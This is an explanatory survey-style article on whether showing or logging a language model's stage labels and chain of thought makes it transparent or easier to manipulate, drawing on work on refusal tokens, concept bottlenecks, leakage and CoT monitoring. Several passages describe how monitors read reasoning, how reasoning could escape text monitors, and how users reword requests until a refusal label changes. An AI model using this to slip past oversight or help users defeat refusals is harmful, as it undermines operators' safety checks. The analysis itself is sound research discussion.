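# Showing or logging a language model's stage labels: does it make the model's behaviour transparent or easier to manipulate?

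## What a stage label is and who can read it

A stage label is a short tag that a language model writes before its reply to name what it is doing or about to do. The tag may come from a fixed list, or the model may word it freely. Many current models write a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, which is a much longer piece of free-text reasoning towards the answer. A stage label or chain of thought is a visible step if someone other than the model can read it. People disagree about whether they can learn what produces the reply by reading visible steps, or whether reading them mainly gives people a way to steer it.

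In an invented example, a phone company runs a support assistant that begins each reply with one of four labels: "answer", "clarify", "refuse" or "escalate". A customer writes that the company has charged her twice for the same month and asks for a refund. The assistant writes "escalate" and then tells her that a member of staff will look at her account. Someone who favours showing the label would point out that the customer now knows what is happening with her request. The company can also count how often the assistant passes work to staff and investigate any reply that doesn't match its label.

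A sceptic has two objections. First, the label may have had little influence on the reply that follows it, in which case it doesn't explain why the assistant did not refund the money. Second, a customer who sees "refuse" change to "answer" when she rewords a request has learned how to get round a refusal, whether or not she has learned the reason for it. The objections are independent, since a label that has no influence on the reply can still show a customer which wording worked.

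### Labels in existing systems

The nearest real counterpart to the support assistant comes from research on emotional support. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, trained crowdworkers to comfort people in distress and asked them to pick a strategy before writing each message. The list had eight entries, among them "question", "reflection of feelings", "providing suggestions" and "others". The team kept 1,053 conversations, put a special token for the strategy in front of each supporter message, and trained dialogue models on the result. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or a piece of one.) A model trained this way writes the strategy first and the message after it. For a conversation so far x, a strategy s and a reply y, the probability of the whole output is

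P(s, y | x) = P(s | x) × P(y | x, s)

The first factor is the choice of label, and the second is the reply given that label. The label is part of the text the model continues, so it can affect every word that follows, though the size of that effect has to be measured by experiment. Liu and colleagues let either the model predict the label token or someone designate it.

Nearly all studies of emotional support conversations assign one label per turn, according to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026). This is a simplification, because human supporters often use several strategies in one turn. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) counts 193 distinct sequences of strategies in the responses of the same dataset, even after merging neighbouring messages that share a strategy. At most eight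 of those sequences can consist of a single strategy.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, used a label for a narrower decision, whether to refuse a request. In their training data they put a "refuse" token before every response that declined a request and a "respond" token before every other response. In a second version they split the refuse token into five, one for each category of refusal, such as incomplete questions, unsafe requests and requests the model cannot carry out. When the trained model runs, it assigns a probability to the refuse token, and the system writes that token only if the probability exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer or user. In their example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the output begins with the refuse token and corrects the mistake, naming H. G. Wells as the author. With a high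 threshold, it begins with the respond token and states that Orwell wrote the book in 1952. Readers can therefore use the token as a sign of whether the model is refusing, and whoever sets the threshold can change how often it refuses. Jain and colleagues add that the reply is not guaranteed to match the token, and they measured refusals by having a second model judge the replies.

*Speech World Model* (Zhou, Lian and colleagues, 2025) describes a more loosely related system. A network of classifiers picks one label for each of four aspects of what a person has just said: the setting (30 options), the speaker's emotion (7), the type of speech act (24) and the underlying goal (14). A language model then uses them to write a short analysis and a reply, but it does not choose the labels, and they describe the person speaking rather than the reply.

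The longest stage labels are marked blocks of reasoning. Models such as Qwen3-8B and the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 write their chain of thought between two markers and put the final answer after the closing one. Software can use the markers to easily separate the reasoning from the answer, so a company can show the answer and withhold the reasoning.

### Tags that another program attaches afterwards

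Some tags look exactly like stage labels, but a separate model adds them, and the model that wrote the reasoning never sees them. *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) split a model's reasoning into steps at the blank lines and used small classifiers to sort the steps into 13 types, including "verification" and "exploration". *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka, 2025) used one model to tag more than 50,000 sentences of reasoning from four others with 20 behaviours, such as "state legal concern" and "intend refusal or safe action".

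A tag of this kind describes the text and plays no part in producing the reply, though it can correlate with the reply's content. Chacón Menke and colleagues found that when the reasoning contained a sentence tagged "suggest safe constructive alternative", the final response scored about one and a half standard deviations lower for harmfulness. Editing the tag in the dataset would not change that response. A tag can affect the output indirectly if a program uses it to trigger a change. Belkhiter and colleagues used a program that stopped the reasoning after a set number of steps of one type and then asked the model for its best answer. This cut token use by 20 to 50%, with a mostly small loss of accuracy.

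Two identical columns in the phone company's log can therefore have different origins. If the assistant wrote "escalate" before its reply, the word was part of the text the model continued. If an analyst's classifier added it the next morning, the column may be more accurate, but it cannot have influenced any reply, and changing it cannot steer the assistant.

### Four readers

Whether a label is exposed depends on the reader. It is exposed to the customer if it appears on her screen. If the interface strips it out, it is hidden from her but may still go into the operator's log, where the company can search it months later. A label is hidden from the operator only if the system doesn't keep it.

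A monitor is a person or a second model that reads a model's steps, actions or both to detect unwanted behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious cases. The system can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. A logged label is of little use to a monitor meant to block replies if the label arrives after the reply has gone out.

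The training grader is the person or program that scores a model's outputs during training. If the score depends on the label, training favours labels that score well, whether or not they are accurate. This is one form of optimisation pressure, meaning training rewards or penalties that change the content of the visible steps. Withholding the steps from the grader does not remove the pressure entirely. Korbak and colleagues point out that human raters who see the reasoning may be influenced by it. A reward model, which learns to imitate human ratings, then carries that influence into training runs where the grader never sees any reasoning.

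Showing a model's text to one group of readers can change the text that other readers see. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show the chain of thought to users, who could then report problems. They worried that this might backfire, because a company whose model's reasoning is public has legal and reputational reasons to train that reasoning to look safe. They made no recommendation either way.

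The readers may also receive different versions of the same step. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four tiers of access: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and an explanation written for the user. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For example, a summary may drop the hesitations and self-corrections that a monitor would need to judge confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A one-word label leaves little to summarise, but an interface can still replace "refuse" with a friendlier term.

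### Access, faithfulness and monitorability

Read access lets someone see a visible step, and write access lets them insert or change one. A person can have one without the other. A customer who sees the label on her screen has only read access, while an operator who sets the threshold for a refuse token has write access but doesn't need to look at any labels. Either kind of access can allow manipulation, because someone with write access can change the label directly and someone with read access can use it as feedback on which requests succeed.

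Faithfulness is how far a visible step reflects what produced the reply. It comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that a yes-or-no notion sets a bar that explanations may never reach, and called for a graded one. On the stricter reading of Li and colleagues, a step is faithful if the model's internal activity encodes the content of the step and that encoding helps to cause the output. Because the computation is hard to observe, many researchers test behaviour instead. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ask a second model to predict how the first will answer a related question, once without its chain of thought and once with it. If the predictor is right in a share a₀ of cases without the chain of thought and a₁ with it, the score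 is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

A predictor that improves from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction, so the score is 25%.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a named property of a model's behaviour from what it can read. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) sorts these properties into three types. Influence concerns why the model gave its answer (did the customer's angry tone lead to the refusal?), process concerns the steps it took (did it check the account first?), and outcome concerns features of the output (did it promise a refund that company policy forbids?). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) looks at two preconditions: whether a person can follow the text, and whether the text contains all the reasoning the output needed. Developers have begun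 to publish measurements of monitorability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, scores a model called Beam with a measure that rewards a monitor for catching the property and penalises false alarms.

Two case studies by Li and colleagues illustrate that evidence for one of these properties does not settle the other. In one, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. Suppressing an internal signal linked to naming a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random signals, which is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the verdict. But a jury of three other models, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, matched the human assessment only 42% of the time, while always guessing "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In the other study, a monitor reliably identified which answers had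 changed after a hint from an authority, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Similarly, a stage label such as "refuse" may give a monitor no information beyond what the reply already shows.

### From reasoning text to short labels

Most experiments on visible steps concern free-text reasoning, and few concern short labels. There are two reasons to expect labels to behave differently.

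A label holds less information than written reasoning. A choice among four words carries at most two bits, and "refuse" cannot give the reason for a refusal unless the list has a separate entry for each reason, as in the five-token version of Jain and colleagues. Many tests of reasoning text penalise a model for not mentioning something that influenced its answer. Almost any label would fail such a test because it is too short to include that information, so failing would not be a sign of concealment. Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring partly because long chains of reasoning have to pass through the written text, which works as the model's memory. A one-word label is too short to serve as that memory.

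Experiments on shortened reasoning are only slightly informative about stage labels. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to reason in fewer tokens and found that brevity alone did not determine how faithful the reasoning was. One model cut its reasoning by 65% and its faithfulness score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, while another cut by around 70% and its score fell from 38.4% to about 21%. But even the model that improved still used about 350 tokens, far more than a one-word label.

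A label is also easier to standardise and check. A program can reject any word that is not on the list, and a judge can compare the word with the reply. The judge model that Jain and colleagues used to tell refusals from answers agreed with human readers on about 91% of a sample of 150 replies. The jury that Li and colleagues used to assess whole security analyses barely agreed with human experts beyond chance. The security task was far harder, so the comparison is only suggestive. A successful check also shows only that the label matches the reply. The label may still be unfaithful, because an assistant could write "refuse" before every refusal without the word affecting what follows. The short list also makes the label easier to change. Someone with write access needs to replace only one word, whereas replacing a chain of thought convincingly means writing several hundred coherent words.

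## What a label can reveal in principle, and why it can also be a means of control

Someone who replaces a one-word label changes the reply only if the reply depends on the label. A short formula helps to separate the possibilities. Let x be the request, l the label and y the reply. The assistant writes a label with probability P(l | x) and then a reply with probability P(y | x, l). Adding up over every label it could have written gives the overall probability of the reply:

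P(y | x) = Σₗ P(l | x) × P(y | x, l)

### Two routes from the request to the reply

The customer's request can affect the reply through the label, by making some labels more likely, each of which then makes some replies more likely. It can also affect the reply directly, whatever the label is, because it is still part of the text that the assistant continues.

If P(y | x, l) = P(y | l), the reply y depends on the request x only through the label l, so a reader who knows the label could not predict the reply any better by also reading the request. At the opposite extreme, P(y | x, l) = P(y | x), and changing the label does not change the probability of any reply.

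A useful assistant's reply can't depend entirely on which of four labels it chose. If the reply depended on "clarify" alone, the assistant could not ask about the duplicate charge, because that label has no information about a charge. The special case is realistic only for a coarse feature of the reply, such as whether it refuses. The label might determine that feature almost completely, while the wording, tone and facts come directly from the request. The claim that a label drives the reply is therefore incomplete unless it names the feature the label drives.

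### Two assistants with the same log

In another invented example, the phone company's log contains 100 requests for which the assistant wrote "refuse". It then refused 95 of them and answered the other 5. An engineer replaces "refuse" with "answer" in all 100 cases, changes nothing else, and has the assistant write the replies again. The table shows two possible results.

| | Replies that answer, with "refuse" | Replies that answer, with "answer" | Label effect |
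|---|---|---|---|
| Label-led assistant | 5 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 85 points |
| Request-led assistant | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0 points |

The label effect is the change in the reply when someone replaces only the label. In the label-led assistant, the label "refuse" causes most refusals. In the request-led assistant, the same features of a request make both the label "refuse" and an actual refusal likely, so the label and reply agree even though the label doesn't influence the reply.

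The original logs are identical, and the engineer could not tell the two assistants apart even with a million more rows of the same kind. Every row pairs a request with the label that the assistant itself wrote for it. She needs to see one of these requests followed by the label "answer", so she has to replace the label herself. The exception is an assistant that picks its labels partly at random. If the company sends it the same request many times, some runs will begin with "refuse" and others with "answer". Comparing those runs is as good as an experiment, because the request is the same in all of them.

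An effect of 85 points is an average, so the assistant may still refuse a few requests under any label. It also covers only one direction of change and one feature of the reply. Putting "refuse" in front of harmless requests might have a much smaller effect, and a label that doesn't change whether the assistant refuses might still make its replies more curt. For real systems, researchers have to measure each of these effects separately.

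### What four labels can carry

Four labels reach their ceiling of two bits (log₂ 4) only if all four are equally common. In general, the average information in a label is

H = −Σₗ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

If the assistant writes "answer" 85% of the time and each of the other labels 5% of the time, H is about 0.85 bits.

The limit matters most when someone wants to know the reason for a decision. Suppose one customer asks for a refund after the deadline, another asks for a stranger's call records, and both see the label "refuse". Even in the label-led assistant, where the label accounts for the refusal, it doesn't show why the assistant chose that label. In the formula, a large label effect describes how the output depends on the label, P(y | x, l), but the reason for the label has to be found in how it depends on the input, P(l | x).

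A label chosen from a longer list can carry more information. With the eight strategies in the emotional-support dataset, a label can carry up to 3 bits. But a list can contain only reasons its designers thought of. A chain of thought of several hundred words can include reasons nobody anticipated, though it may still omit the true one.

### Why a label that informs also controls

Anyone who reads a label to learn what produced a reply assumes that a different label would probably have led to a different reply. If so, someone who can change the label can probably change the reply too. In the label-led assistant, changing "refuse" to "answer" produces 85 more answers per 100 requests. The label effect therefore measures both how much the label explains and how much control it gives to anyone with write access.

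This kind of tampering does not affect the request-led assistant, but the assistant's label does not show what causes its behaviour. A program that predicts a refusal whenever the label is "refuse" will still be right 95% of the time, which may be accurate enough to alert a member of staff before the assistant finishes writing.

If everyone can read the label but almost nobody can change it, outsiders can use it to explain the model's behaviour but not to control it. This doesn't restrict the operator, who has write access by default. A company that wanted to pay fewer refunds could make "refuse" more likely. A customer who read the label would correctly learn that it produced her refusal, but not that the company had made that label more likely.

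Read access alone gives no control over the label, but a patient customer can try different wordings, see which label each produces, and roughly estimate P(l | x). This works equally well on the label-led and the request-led assistant, because in both the label predicts the reply.

A user can also learn from the model's replies, so a label gives her extra feedback only if it arrives sooner than the reply, is less ambiguous, or distinguishes cases where the replies look alike. A bare "refuse" in front of an obvious refusal adds almost nothing, but a label that gives the category of refusal tells both honest and malicious users more. An honest customer who sees "incomplete question" knows what to supply, while someone trying to get round a safety rule can see when a new wording has moved the request out of the "unsafe" category.

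### Models built to pass everything through named concepts

Some image-recognition systems come close to the special case in which everything passes through the label. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict a set of concepts chosen by people and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For one task, the networks graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten clinical features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space as the concepts. For the other, they identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

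The restriction did not reduce accuracy much. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 on a grade from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best bottleneck model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

Because the answer depends on the concepts, correcting the concepts can improve the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist who replaces the network's predicted concepts with the true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. They also trained a network that predicts both the concepts and the answer directly from the image, c ← x → y. This network had the lowest error of all on the birds, 16.2%, but editing its concepts has no effect on its answer, as with the request-led assistant.

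Language models with stage labels resemble a possible extension that Koh and colleagues discuss, in which the answer depends on the concepts and also directly on the input. They call the direct connection a side channel. It prevents clean edits to a single concept, because the network may still pick up that concept from the input. If someone changes the label on a request for a stranger's call records from "refuse" to "answer", the request still contains everything that made a refusal likely.

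Even with a strict bottleneck, edits don't always work as intended. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with much more weight on predicting the grade than on predicting the concepts. Giving this model the true concepts made its grades slightly worse, because its internal values no longer matched the clinical concepts well. They also stress that an edit tests only the model. Changing the predicted value for a bone spur shows how the network uses that value, but it doesn't show whether bone spurs cause arthritis. Similarly, replacing a "refuse" label can show that the label produced a refusal, but not that the refusal was justified.

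### Information that leaks past the names

Even when a model has to base every prediction on named concepts, its reports of those concepts can contain more information than the names suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to report two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", using training and test images that contained no fours or fives. A second network then predicted from those two reports alone whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, when it should have been right 50% of the time because the true answer to both concepts was always "no".

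The reports were probabilities, and the extra information was in their exact values. If a network gives one image a 3% chance of being a four and another a 0.1% chance, those values reflect how much each image resembles a four, and that resemblance happens to help distinguish odd from even. Researchers call this leakage. There is leakage about the task when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the network's representation of it, Y is the answer, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about the other.

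In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the network had named concepts for only two of them. After training on the concepts and the answer together, it scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network that received only the true values of the two facts scored 0.875. The first network had put information about the third fact into the concepts meant for the other two.

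Anyone who took those concepts at face value would have misunderstood how the network reached its answers. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that leakage makes a model's reasoning unclear to human overseers, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of training on named concepts.

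A written label prevents the leak that Mahinpei and colleagues found in the digits of probabilities, because the word "refuse" is the same whether the assistant gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. They found that yes-or-no concepts can also leak when there are enough of them, but a single choice from a list of four can carry at most 2 bits. In a labelled assistant, the extra information bypasses the label instead, and this limit doesn't apply there. A chain of thought has more room for leakage than a single label, because hundreds of word choices could carry information that a person would not get from the words' ordinary meaning.

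*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not necessarily a defect, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a network that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. In one experiment, a bird classifier restricted to 22 named concepts was right 47.6% of the time, while one with 22 named concepts and 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time.

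People could still steer the leaky classifier by correcting its concepts, but this depended on how it was trained. Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty for wrong answers given after the true concept values had been filled in. Classifiers with a large side channel barely responded to corrections unless they were trained with this penalty. Trained with the penalty, the leaky classifier also relied on much the same concepts as the restricted one. On average, the two shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted values for each species, about as many as two separately trained copies of the restricted classifier shared.

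This is good evidence, at least for image classifiers, that a named step can give people control and a true partial explanation even when a lot of information bypasses it. But the partial explanation may not include the part an overseer cares about. If a customer's angry tone makes the assistant's reply less helpful without changing the label, an engineer could find that the label has a large effect on the reply and still miss the influence of the tone. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a network restricted to an incomplete list cannot fully explain its predictions either, and is much less accurate.

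### Gaming a rule that people can see

A customer who can read labels but not change them can still change what she submits. Computer scientists study this behaviour as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books nobody reads. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

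They model the situation as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a player called Contestant sees the rule and may give up points to change his input. He gains 1 point if accepted and loses 1 if rejected, so he will make a change that gets him accepted only if it takes less than 2 points.

Jury can allow for this in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants families with at least 100 books, each extra book costs 0.04, and parents will buy at most 49. The school then publishes a threshold of 149. A family with 100 books buys 49 more for 1.96 and gets in. A family with 99 would need 50 more, which would cost 2.00, and doesn't buy them. The public rule still sorts families correctly, although some who qualify must buy books they don't need.

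For a broad class of cost functions that includes this example, Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule. For cost functions in general, the problem is computationally intractable. The approach depends on disguise being difficult or expensive, because anyone could meet any threshold if books were free. Rewording a request to an assistant takes almost no effort.

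Hiding the rule is an unreliable alternative, according to Hardt and colleagues, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) likewise argues that opacity leads people to try to learn the hidden rule and then game it. Even if the phone company hides the label, customers still see the reply and may be able to infer the rule from it.

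The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as deliberately changing an algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic it is meant to estimate. If a health scheme rewards people for the activity recorded by their fitness trackers, putting the tracker on a dog is gaming, but taking up exercise is not. Designers can respond by revealing less, using more data, changing the rule often or relying on factors that people can't easily alter. Bambauer and Zarsky use the word neutrally, since people game systems for good reasons as well as bad ones. They note that gaming takes time and information, so wealthier and better-educated people are usually better placed to do it.

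Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reply that decision-makers exaggerate the danger of disclosure. In their view, it does harm only if the rule relies on a loose proxy, people can realistically change that proxy, and doing so leads to a wrong decision. A loan applicant who learns that lenders look at late payments may start paying on time, which makes her a better borrower. A short jobseeker who learns that an employer prefers tall shelf-stackers can't change her height, but she can point out that the lower shelves need stacking too. Disclosure can also be partial, as when banks reveal which factors they use but not their exact weights.

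*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) draws a causal distinction between improvement, which changes the outcome a rule predicts, and gaming, which changes only the prediction. People choose between them based on how difficult and effective each is, according to *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025). In its model, people just short of the threshold prefer easy but uncertain manipulation to difficult but certain improvement. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) studies how a decision-maker can benefit from strategic responses by using them to discover which features affect the outcome.

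Visible labels can help users improve legitimate requests, but they can also help users game the assistant. A customer who sees "clarify" can add her account number, and one who sees "refuse" can reword a legitimate question that the assistant misread. Someone with a forbidden request can use the same labels to keep disguising it until the label changes.

Cofone and Strandburg's reassurance applies only partly to stage labels. Two of their three conditions for harm are usually present, because the wording of a request is a loose proxy for its purpose and anyone can easily change it. Harm then depends on the third condition, whether the new answer is a mistake. The case for showing labels is strongest when they tell people what is missing from a request and weakest when they mark forbidden purposes, since a person with such a purpose can't improve the request without giving up what they want.

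### Readable reasoning or internal states

Although some influences may bypass the text, Korbak and colleagues make the case for overseers using the chain of thought while people can still read it. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token they write. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only as written text. Sufficiently hard tasks require more successive steps than the layers allow, so their calculations must pass through the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites earlier experimental work for the same conclusion.

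People can usually follow this text because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring less dependable on these tasks because further training could remove this tendency. Even on hard tasks, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. They recommend that developers measure monitorability and consider it when training and releasing models, but treat monitoring as one of several safeguards.

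The argument from necessity doesn't extend to stage labels, since an assistant can refuse a request without first writing "refuse".

There is also a case for putting more effort into monitoring internal states, because a network's text can't be expected to show all of its computation. The network processes the whole request before it writes its first word, and does much more computation for each word after that. The most worrying computation would lead to harm without leaving a readable trace, and a monitor that sees only text could not detect it. Even if current models are bad at hiding their reasoning, that is weak evidence that later ones will be. Developers also adopted chains of thought mainly because they improve performance, and might switch to something less readable if it worked better.

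The two positions are compatible for now, since someone who wants better tools for reading internal states can still read the chain of thought. They differ over how much safety should depend on the text. Korbak and colleagues point out that research on internal states needs further breakthroughs before it produces dependable oversight tools. One difficulty is accuracy. When Koh and colleagues tried to read bird attributes from the internal activity of an ordinary network, they were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for a network trained to report the attributes. Even a correct reading would not have shown that the attribute affected the answer. Testing that requires an intervention, like the one in which Li and colleagues suppressed an internal signal and found modest evidence of a connection.

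An internal signal that passes such a test can also be used to control the model. Espinosa Zarlenga cites work in which researchers find features inside language models and adjust them to change specific behaviours. Far fewer people can do this than can edit a label, because it requires access to the network's internal activity, not just its text.

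## Whether the label drives the reply

Few people have measured how much the label affects the reply in real systems. Many more have cut, altered or rewritten a model's longer reasoning, and others have looked for signs inside the model that its answer was fixed before it finished writing.

### Correct, predicted and random labels

Liu and colleagues ran something close to a replacement test on their emotional-support models, which were small versions of the dialogue models BlenderBot and DialoGPT. They varied whether the strategy label was the human supporter's choice at that point in the conversation, the model's own prediction, or a random pick.

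The models' replies were more like the human's message when they were given the human's label than when they predicted the label themselves. On a measure of shared words and word pairs, BlenderBot's score rose from 5.35 to 6.31 and DialoGPT's from 5.00 to 5.52. The label must have changed the replies for the scores to rise, but small changes in wording may explain much of the gain. Messages labelled "question" in this dataset often contain "do you" or "are you", and a model could match those words without asking the same question as the human.

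Liu and colleagues tested random labels by having people chat with two versions of BlenderBot, one with predicted labels and one with random labels, and compare them. In 100 comparisons, participants preferred the version with predicted labels 56 times overall and the random version 36 times. The gap was widest for helpful suggestions (48 to 27) and narrowest for comforting (47 to 39), where chance could explain it. The random version used each strategy about as often as human supporters do, so its problem was asking questions or giving advice at the wrong moments, not doing so too often.

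People evidently notice when the labels are wrong, but their preferences don't measure how strongly a label controls the reply. Liu and colleagues did not count how often replies carried out the strategy in a random label. If the label was "providing suggestions" before the person had explained the problem, the model may have given premature advice, which would mean the label had strong control. Or it may have written a vague mixture of advice and questions, which people would also have disliked.

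Zhou and colleagues' experiments on spoken conversation also don't show how a reply would change if someone replaced the label "anger" with "neutral". They changed one label, such as the speaker's emotion, and measured the effect on another label, such as the type of speech act. They also compared replies from a language model that received the labels with replies from one that had similar training but no labels. A judge model scored the replies 8.08 with labels and 5.82 without.

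### Adjusting the refusal token

Jain and colleagues provide the best evidence on a label that announces a refusal. They gave 1,379 requests to a version of Llama 3 8B that uses refuse and respond tokens. The correct behaviour was to refuse 1,000 of the requests and answer the other 379, which only resembled requests the model should refuse.

When the model generated the token itself, the reply usually matched it. After "refuse", the model refused in 1,019 of 1,048 cases (97%), and after "respond", it answered in 277 of 323 (86%). As with the phone company's log, this agreement doesn't show whether the token caused the refusal.

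Many of the mismatches after "refuse" were partial refusals. When a user asked for the model's personal opinion on climate change, the model wrote a refusal token and a disclaimer that it has no opinions, then described the scientific consensus. The judge model counted replies like this as answers. Without the token, the model left out the disclaimer. This is a single example, but it suggests that a label can change a reply without changing whether it counts as a refusal.

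Stronger evidence comes from changing the threshold for writing "refuse". When Jain and colleagues set it at 10%, the refusal rate on the 379 answerable requests rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. The rate also rose where refusal was appropriate, for example from 90.7% to 95.0% on incomplete questions.

The rise of 9.5 points is an average over all 379 requests, including those whose token stayed the same. Let s be the share of requests whose token changed from "respond" to "refuse", and e the label effect among them. Ignoring any changes in the other direction,

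s × e ≈ 9.5 points

If the new threshold changed a tenth of the tokens, almost every change produced a refusal. If it changed a third of them, a change raised the refusal rate by about 29 points on average. We can't tell which is true from the refusal rates alone, but they rule out the label having no effect.

Control was more precise with a separate token for each category of refusal. Lowering the threshold for two of the five categories raised their refusal rates from about 85% to 90% and from 86% to 94%, while refusals of answerable requests barely changed (11.6% to 11.9%). When Jain and colleagues blocked one token at a time, refusals usually fell in the matching category and not in the others. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person. Many of these also fit another category, so the model wrote that category's refusal token instead. If an operator removes one label,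 the model may therefore still reach the same reply through another.

The request can also produce a refusal without the token. In a second experiment, on questions about recent events, Jain and colleagues raised the threshold in steps to its maximum, and the model still refused about 35% of the questions it should have answered. They attribute this to a tendency to refuse that the model learned from its general training data. For this model at least, both routes in the earlier formula affect the reply. The token changes how often the model refuses, but the request has some influence that the token can't override.

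### Setting concepts inside a language model

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, tried to close the second route. They gave Llama 3 8B a final stage in which some internal units stand for named concepts, such as "sport" or "business". Unnamed units carry whatever else the model needs to write a sentence. The concepts are numbers inside the network and don't appear as labels in the text.

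The unnamed units are a side channel, like the one in the image classifiers, and could let the model write about sport without using the "sport" unit. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a second network to guess the concept from the unnamed units, while training those units to make its guesses useless. This pushed information about the concepts out of the unnamed units.

To test the result, they set one concept to a high value and the others to zero, let the model write 100 tokens with no request, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. The table compares the model with and without the extra training.

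| Texts (number of concepts) | Unit detects the concept, without → with | Text follows the concept, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 96.8% → 96.4% | 57% → 82% |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 98.3% → 98.6% | 69% → 95% |
| News (4) | 94.2% → 94.4% | 52% → 85% |
| Encyclopaedia entries (14) | 99.3% → 99.2% | 21% → 76% |

The two models would seem equally good to anyone who only read the units, and the difference appears when someone changes a unit, as with the label-led and request-led assistants. Sun and colleagues describe steering without the extra training as close to random, which is roughly true for the film reviews. With 14 topics, however, random guessing would succeed only 7% of the time, so even the weaker model responded a little.

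The model received no request in this test, so nothing in the input competed with the concept. Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot that receives requests, with one unit for harmless replies and another for toxic ones. Steering worked in about 91% of cases.

A simpler version of their system classifies text and has no unnamed units. When they switched off the unit named "overpriced" in a classifier of restaurant and shop reviews, 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate model found a clear complaint about price in 79% of them, so the unit was doing roughly what its name suggests. In the other 21%, the separate model may have been wrong, or the unit may have responded to something besides price.

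### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an influential early set of experiments on chains of thought. The experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

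The truncation test cuts the reasoning after each sentence and makes the model answer with what is left. If the model gives its original answer after one sentence out of five, the last four probably didn't affect the choice. The score is roughly the share of answers that differ from the original, averaged over all the cuts.

In the error test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer was 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model evidently used the false number. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

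| Questions | Truncation score | Error score | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

How much the reasoning text affects the answer seems to depend on the task. Reasoning first, instead of answering immediately, changed more than 60% of the answers to the algebra problems but under 10% on the three easiest sets. Answers to the logic problems depended on the written reasoning more than most, even though reasoning barely improved their accuracy.

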